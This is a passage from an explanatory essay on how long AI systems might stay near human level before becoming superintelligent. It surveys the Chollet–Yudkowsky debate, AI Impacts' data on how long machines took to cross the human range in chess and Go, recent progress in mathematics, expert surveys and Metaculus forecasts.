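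Sotala's estimate of how soon this could happen became more cautious as the paper was revised. The 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* called it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. The later manuscript's abstract omits this claim. The manuscript concludes that progress could be very fast if a human-level machine needed only to scale up what it already had, but would otherwise depend on new algorithms and hardware.

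### Does a mind need a culture?

Chollet raised a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He was writing about self-improving AI, but much of his argument applies to any machine expected to surpass people. He argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system that includes a brain, a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak normally afterwards, and he says a clever person raised in the jungle would be just a hairless ape. The cleverest people alive today don't take over the world, so Chollet thinks our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. He concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve no more than a smart person does.

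Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance on average over all possible problems. He infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that most possible problems have no pattern, whereas the world we live in has many. He illustrates this with a rule of Laplace's for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

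(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. A rule that always predicts 73% does slightly better if 73% is right, but badly on most other coins. Laplace's rule works for any fixed bias. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule can't detect, and Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short program could produce. So some learners are more general than others in any world with patterns, which is all the argument from faster learning needs.

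Yudkowsky also denies that feral children show how much of human intelligence comes from culture. Human children have nearly always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. He argues that the cleverest people don't show the limits of intelligence either, because their brains have almost the same design as everyone else's. We likewise couldn't learn whether humans can build rockets by studying the cleverest chimpanzees.

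Yudkowsky's main example is Go. Human players had centuries of culture to learn from, and AlphaGo Zero overtook them in three days without studying any of their games. Chollet could fairly reply that in most of the world, unlike in Go, the learner isn't given the rules. Yudkowsky accepts that a learner always needs some experience, but points out that "some" could mean three days or three decades. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much experience a job like the dispatcher's would require.

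They also disagree about whether slow brains are holding back AI research. Chollet says they never were a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be 50 times faster. Under the earlier formula, a gain of 50 requires researchers to spend about 52 times as long thinking about each result as waiting for it, so someone who thinks for a day could wait only about half an hour. Yudkowsky does expect the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments. If they had to run the two-day experiments in the earlier table, the gain would be no more than 1.5.

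Chollet's point about culture is weaker against an AGI than against a brain in the jungle, because the AGI would already have read most of what people have written. Culture would matter more once the AGI had learned everything people could teach it. People have moved beyond what they inherited by dividing up the work, disagreeing, and passing on the ideas that survived. Copies of an AGI that did different jobs and pooled their results could do something similar, and much faster. But they would have less to disagree about at first, because they would all start with the same weights.

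## How long machines stay near human level

If the argument is right, machines should pass through the human range quickly. The best AI dispatcher would be about as good as a decent human one for a few years at most. We can compare this prediction with how long machines took to pass through the human range at tasks they have mastered, and with what forecasters expect. But some people expect a quick passage because human brains are all so alike, which is unrelated to learning speed.

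### Is the human range narrow?

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, sets out this reasoning in order to reject it. The slowest and cleverest people have brains of almost the same design, so human ability must occupy a very narrow band among all possible minds. AI progress would then cross the band in a blink, and no machine would spend years "being employable but cognitively limited". According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, Yudkowsky defends this picture of the human range. (AI Impacts is a research group that Katja Grace helped to found.)

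Grace replies that two things can share a design and still perform very differently. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can make it fast in an afternoon. Someone who has just built their first car that goes two miles an hour may need two centuries to make it equally fast. People may likewise differ in intelligence because they have different faults in the same good design. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations and natural selection removes some of them, so people's abilities would vary even if the brain's design were very hard to improve. As an extreme example, a dead brain closely resembles a living one, but machines did not quickly surpass living brains after they surpassed dead ones.

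A reader objected that computers might quickly become better instances of their existing design. Grace answered that it would be strange for engineers to have a good design and only broken copies of it, since the best AI at any time is the best they know how to make. This is usually true, but language models are a partial exception. OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many weights, and it could do far more. An AGI that had learned little would be another exception, because it would need more experience rather than a new design. Grace's objection therefore defeats the inference from similar brains but doesn't affect the argument from faster learning.

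It isn't clear how wide the human range is. AI Impacts thinks it is wide, citing William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. A commenter in the online discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* cites the psychologist David Wechsler for the opposite view, that on abilities with a natural scale, including physical ones like running, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst. Both could be right if, as Shockley suggested to explain his finding, publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities whose effects multiply. Someone a third better at each would then publish about ten times as much, because (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10. We can't infer from either ratio how long engineers would need to get a machine from one end of the range to the other.

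### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts has measured this directly for several tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, under which a player who is D points ahead of an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points means scoring about 91%. Beginners are rated about 800, average players 1500 and professionals 2200. The first complete chess program, in 1957, played at about 800, though the source for that figure is poor. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player was stronger overall, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2851.

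*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987, and it dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match that May, and by October a new version could win 89 games out of 100 against the May version. If the May version would have won more than 11% of a long series of games against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half of one.

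The next table adds AI Impacts' other cases. The time for ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, comes from AI Impacts (2020).

| Task | Starting level | Finishing level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Could challenge a respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Rated above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
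| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Better than the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| ImageNet | Person without training | Person with training | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (a quiz show) | Weaker champions | Better than the best champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 years |

The last two times are short partly because they cover only part of the human range. AI Impacts guesses that the time for *Jeopardy!* would have been at least a decade if measured from beginner level.

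Chess programs seem to have improved at a fairly steady rate as they passed through human level. They gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. At those rates, a program would take about 40 years to go from the average player's rating of 1500 to a rating 400 points above Kasparov's. That is roughly the chess equivalent of going from AGI, defined as median human level, to superintelligence.

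The 49 years may be the wrong period to measure, because they include the time people took to find better designs and build faster computers, as well as the time any one design took to learn. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. A participant in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not count those four hours as a quick crossing of the human range, because other programs had reached weak human level decades earlier, but accepts that they may be more relevant to forecasting.

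Which time is relevant to the argument from faster learning depends on how much an AGI still has to learn when it reaches human level. AlphaZero passed the level of a beginner very early in its training, so it had a lot of improvement left. An AGI that started out knowing little and learned on the job might be in the same position. But developers might instead reach AGI by getting the last improvements out of a design that had already trained on most of what people have written. Such a machine could stay near human level until someone found a better design. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect this in his 2026 post *My AI Opinions*. Improving might be much harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, he says, because there are fewer examples of top-level work to train on. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, since it needed no human games.

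### A faster crossing in mathematics

Machines have improved much faster at mathematics than they did at chess. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which solved on average 1.8 of the 15 problems in that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. In September, OpenAI reported that its o1 model averaged 11.1. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, though five teenage contestants got full marks.

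Models have since moved from contests to research. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof constructs a flow that breaks down after a finite time, in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that is right, AI went in about two and a half years from failing most problems in a school contest to helping solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for over 160 years.

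This is the best case so far for a short stay near human level. However, between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI developed a new method for training models to reason at length before answering, and other improvements followed, so the progress did not come from one system learning on its own. Mathematics also involves unusually little waiting for results.

If machines cross the human range quickly in one field, that is weak evidence that they will cross it quickly in general ability. Suppose they take three years to cross it in each of ten fields, but start on a new field only every two years. Crossing it in all ten would take 21 years. Since machines' abilities are so uneven, the delay between starting one field and the next could matter more than the time each field takes.

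Lists of completed crossings of the human range also leave out the slowest cases. When AI Impacts surveyed the range, robots were still bad at tasks that most people find easy. The roboticist Aaron Dollar estimated that in 20 years robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level.

But the board games may exaggerate how long machines would stay near human level in general intelligence. Most of the difference between a beginner and a champion comes from practice, since a gifted child can become a champion in about ten years with the same brain. AI Impacts acknowledges that training may have smaller effects on general intelligence, which would narrow the range machines have to cross.

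### What the experts expected

Forecasts of the interval avoid some of these problems because they are about general ability. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of 170 respondents from 2012 and 2013. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and superintelligence as greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. If the probability rises steadily between those points, it reaches 50% after about 19 years. If more of the rise comes early, it could reach 50% after about ten years.

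AI Impacts uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" more demandingly, to mean AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2016 survey, the median respondent thought there was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching that level, and a 50% chance within 30 years. In 2022 the 30-year figure was 60%. The expected interval was no shorter than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, even though these machines already beat human workers at everything when the interval begins. The respondents' idea of "vastly better" may have been more demanding too, or they may not have thought much about the definitions.

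There is good evidence that wording affects the results of these surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest one, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents in the analysis had published at leading AI venues. The researchers who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year difference is hard to justify, and the researchers don't know why it is so large. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, differences of a few years between forecasts of how long machines will stay near human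 level may mean little.

### Months or years after AGI

The Metaculus forecasting question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the interval between weak AGI and superintelligent AI. The bar for weak AGI is fairly low. A single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns and on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The bar for superintelligence is much higher. The AI must match or beat the best people at any task humans could do in 2021, including sport and Nobel-level science, either itself or through machines it designs. This definition includes fast learning, because the AI doesn't have to know how to do each task already, as long as it can acquire the ability within seven days.

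| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 months | 42.2 months | 141.6 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 8.2 months | 29.9 months | 120 months |

By late October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 32.6 months. The forecasters disagreed widely or were very unsure. In July 2025 they gave only a 1.2% chance that superintelligence would come within about a day of weak AGI, a 25% chance that it would take less than nine months, and a 12.1% chance that it would take more than 50 years.

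The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a computer model of AI progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model has no stage called AGI. Its main earlier milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the December 2025 version, 一色 (Isshiki)'s *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives representative dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The dates are 38 months apart, but the model's median interval could be different, because the difference between two medians needn't equal the median of the differences. An Automated Coder might also fall well short of AGI in other fields, so the interval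 from AGI to superintelligence could be shorter.

The group has also published a faster scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. By November 2026 the project's dates had moved closer again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, unlike the project, puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027 at less than 50%, though not much less. An earlier date for that milestone doesn't by itself imply a shorter interval between it and superintelligence.

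An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews gives a rough idea of how many AI researchers think superintelligence needs a new invention. Of the 103 who took part, 52.4% thought AGI would require a breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. At least one in six therefore seems to think that superintelligence needs a breakthrough that AGI does not. The share could be much higher, because those who answered yes to both questions may have had different breakthroughs in mind.

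The poll defined AGI as at least the level of a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Among respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed and 5.9% said superintelligence did. So most of those who think AGI has arrived don't think it was superintelligent on arrival. This group is only about 17 people, and they may be applying a generous standard for AGI, but their view contradicts the boldest form of the argument.

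### Why the forecasts don't isolate faster learning

Few of these forecasts isolate the effect of faster learning. The AI Futures Model includes recursive self-improvement. Metaculus and the expert surveys allow superintelligence to arrive by any route, and many respondents probably had recursive self-improvement in mind. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, combinations of many systems, and recursive improvement. They expect that several could operate at once.

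Removing self-improvement from a forecast could change it greatly. Suppose someone expects an interval of 33 months because they think AI researchers will make progress five times faster on average. Without that speed-up, the same progress would take 165 months, or almost 14 years. If they had instead assumed a speed-up of 1.5 times, removing it would lengthen the interval to only about four years. Both assumptions fit the same published median, so we can't infer the effect of faster learning from the median alone.

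The two effects may be hard to separate even after AGI arrives, because AI systems already do much of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. At OpenAI's research organization, AI agents were doing 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An AGI in these conditions would be learning new jobs while other AI systems, or its own copies, worked on its successor. If superintelligence followed within a year, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from what the AGI had learned.
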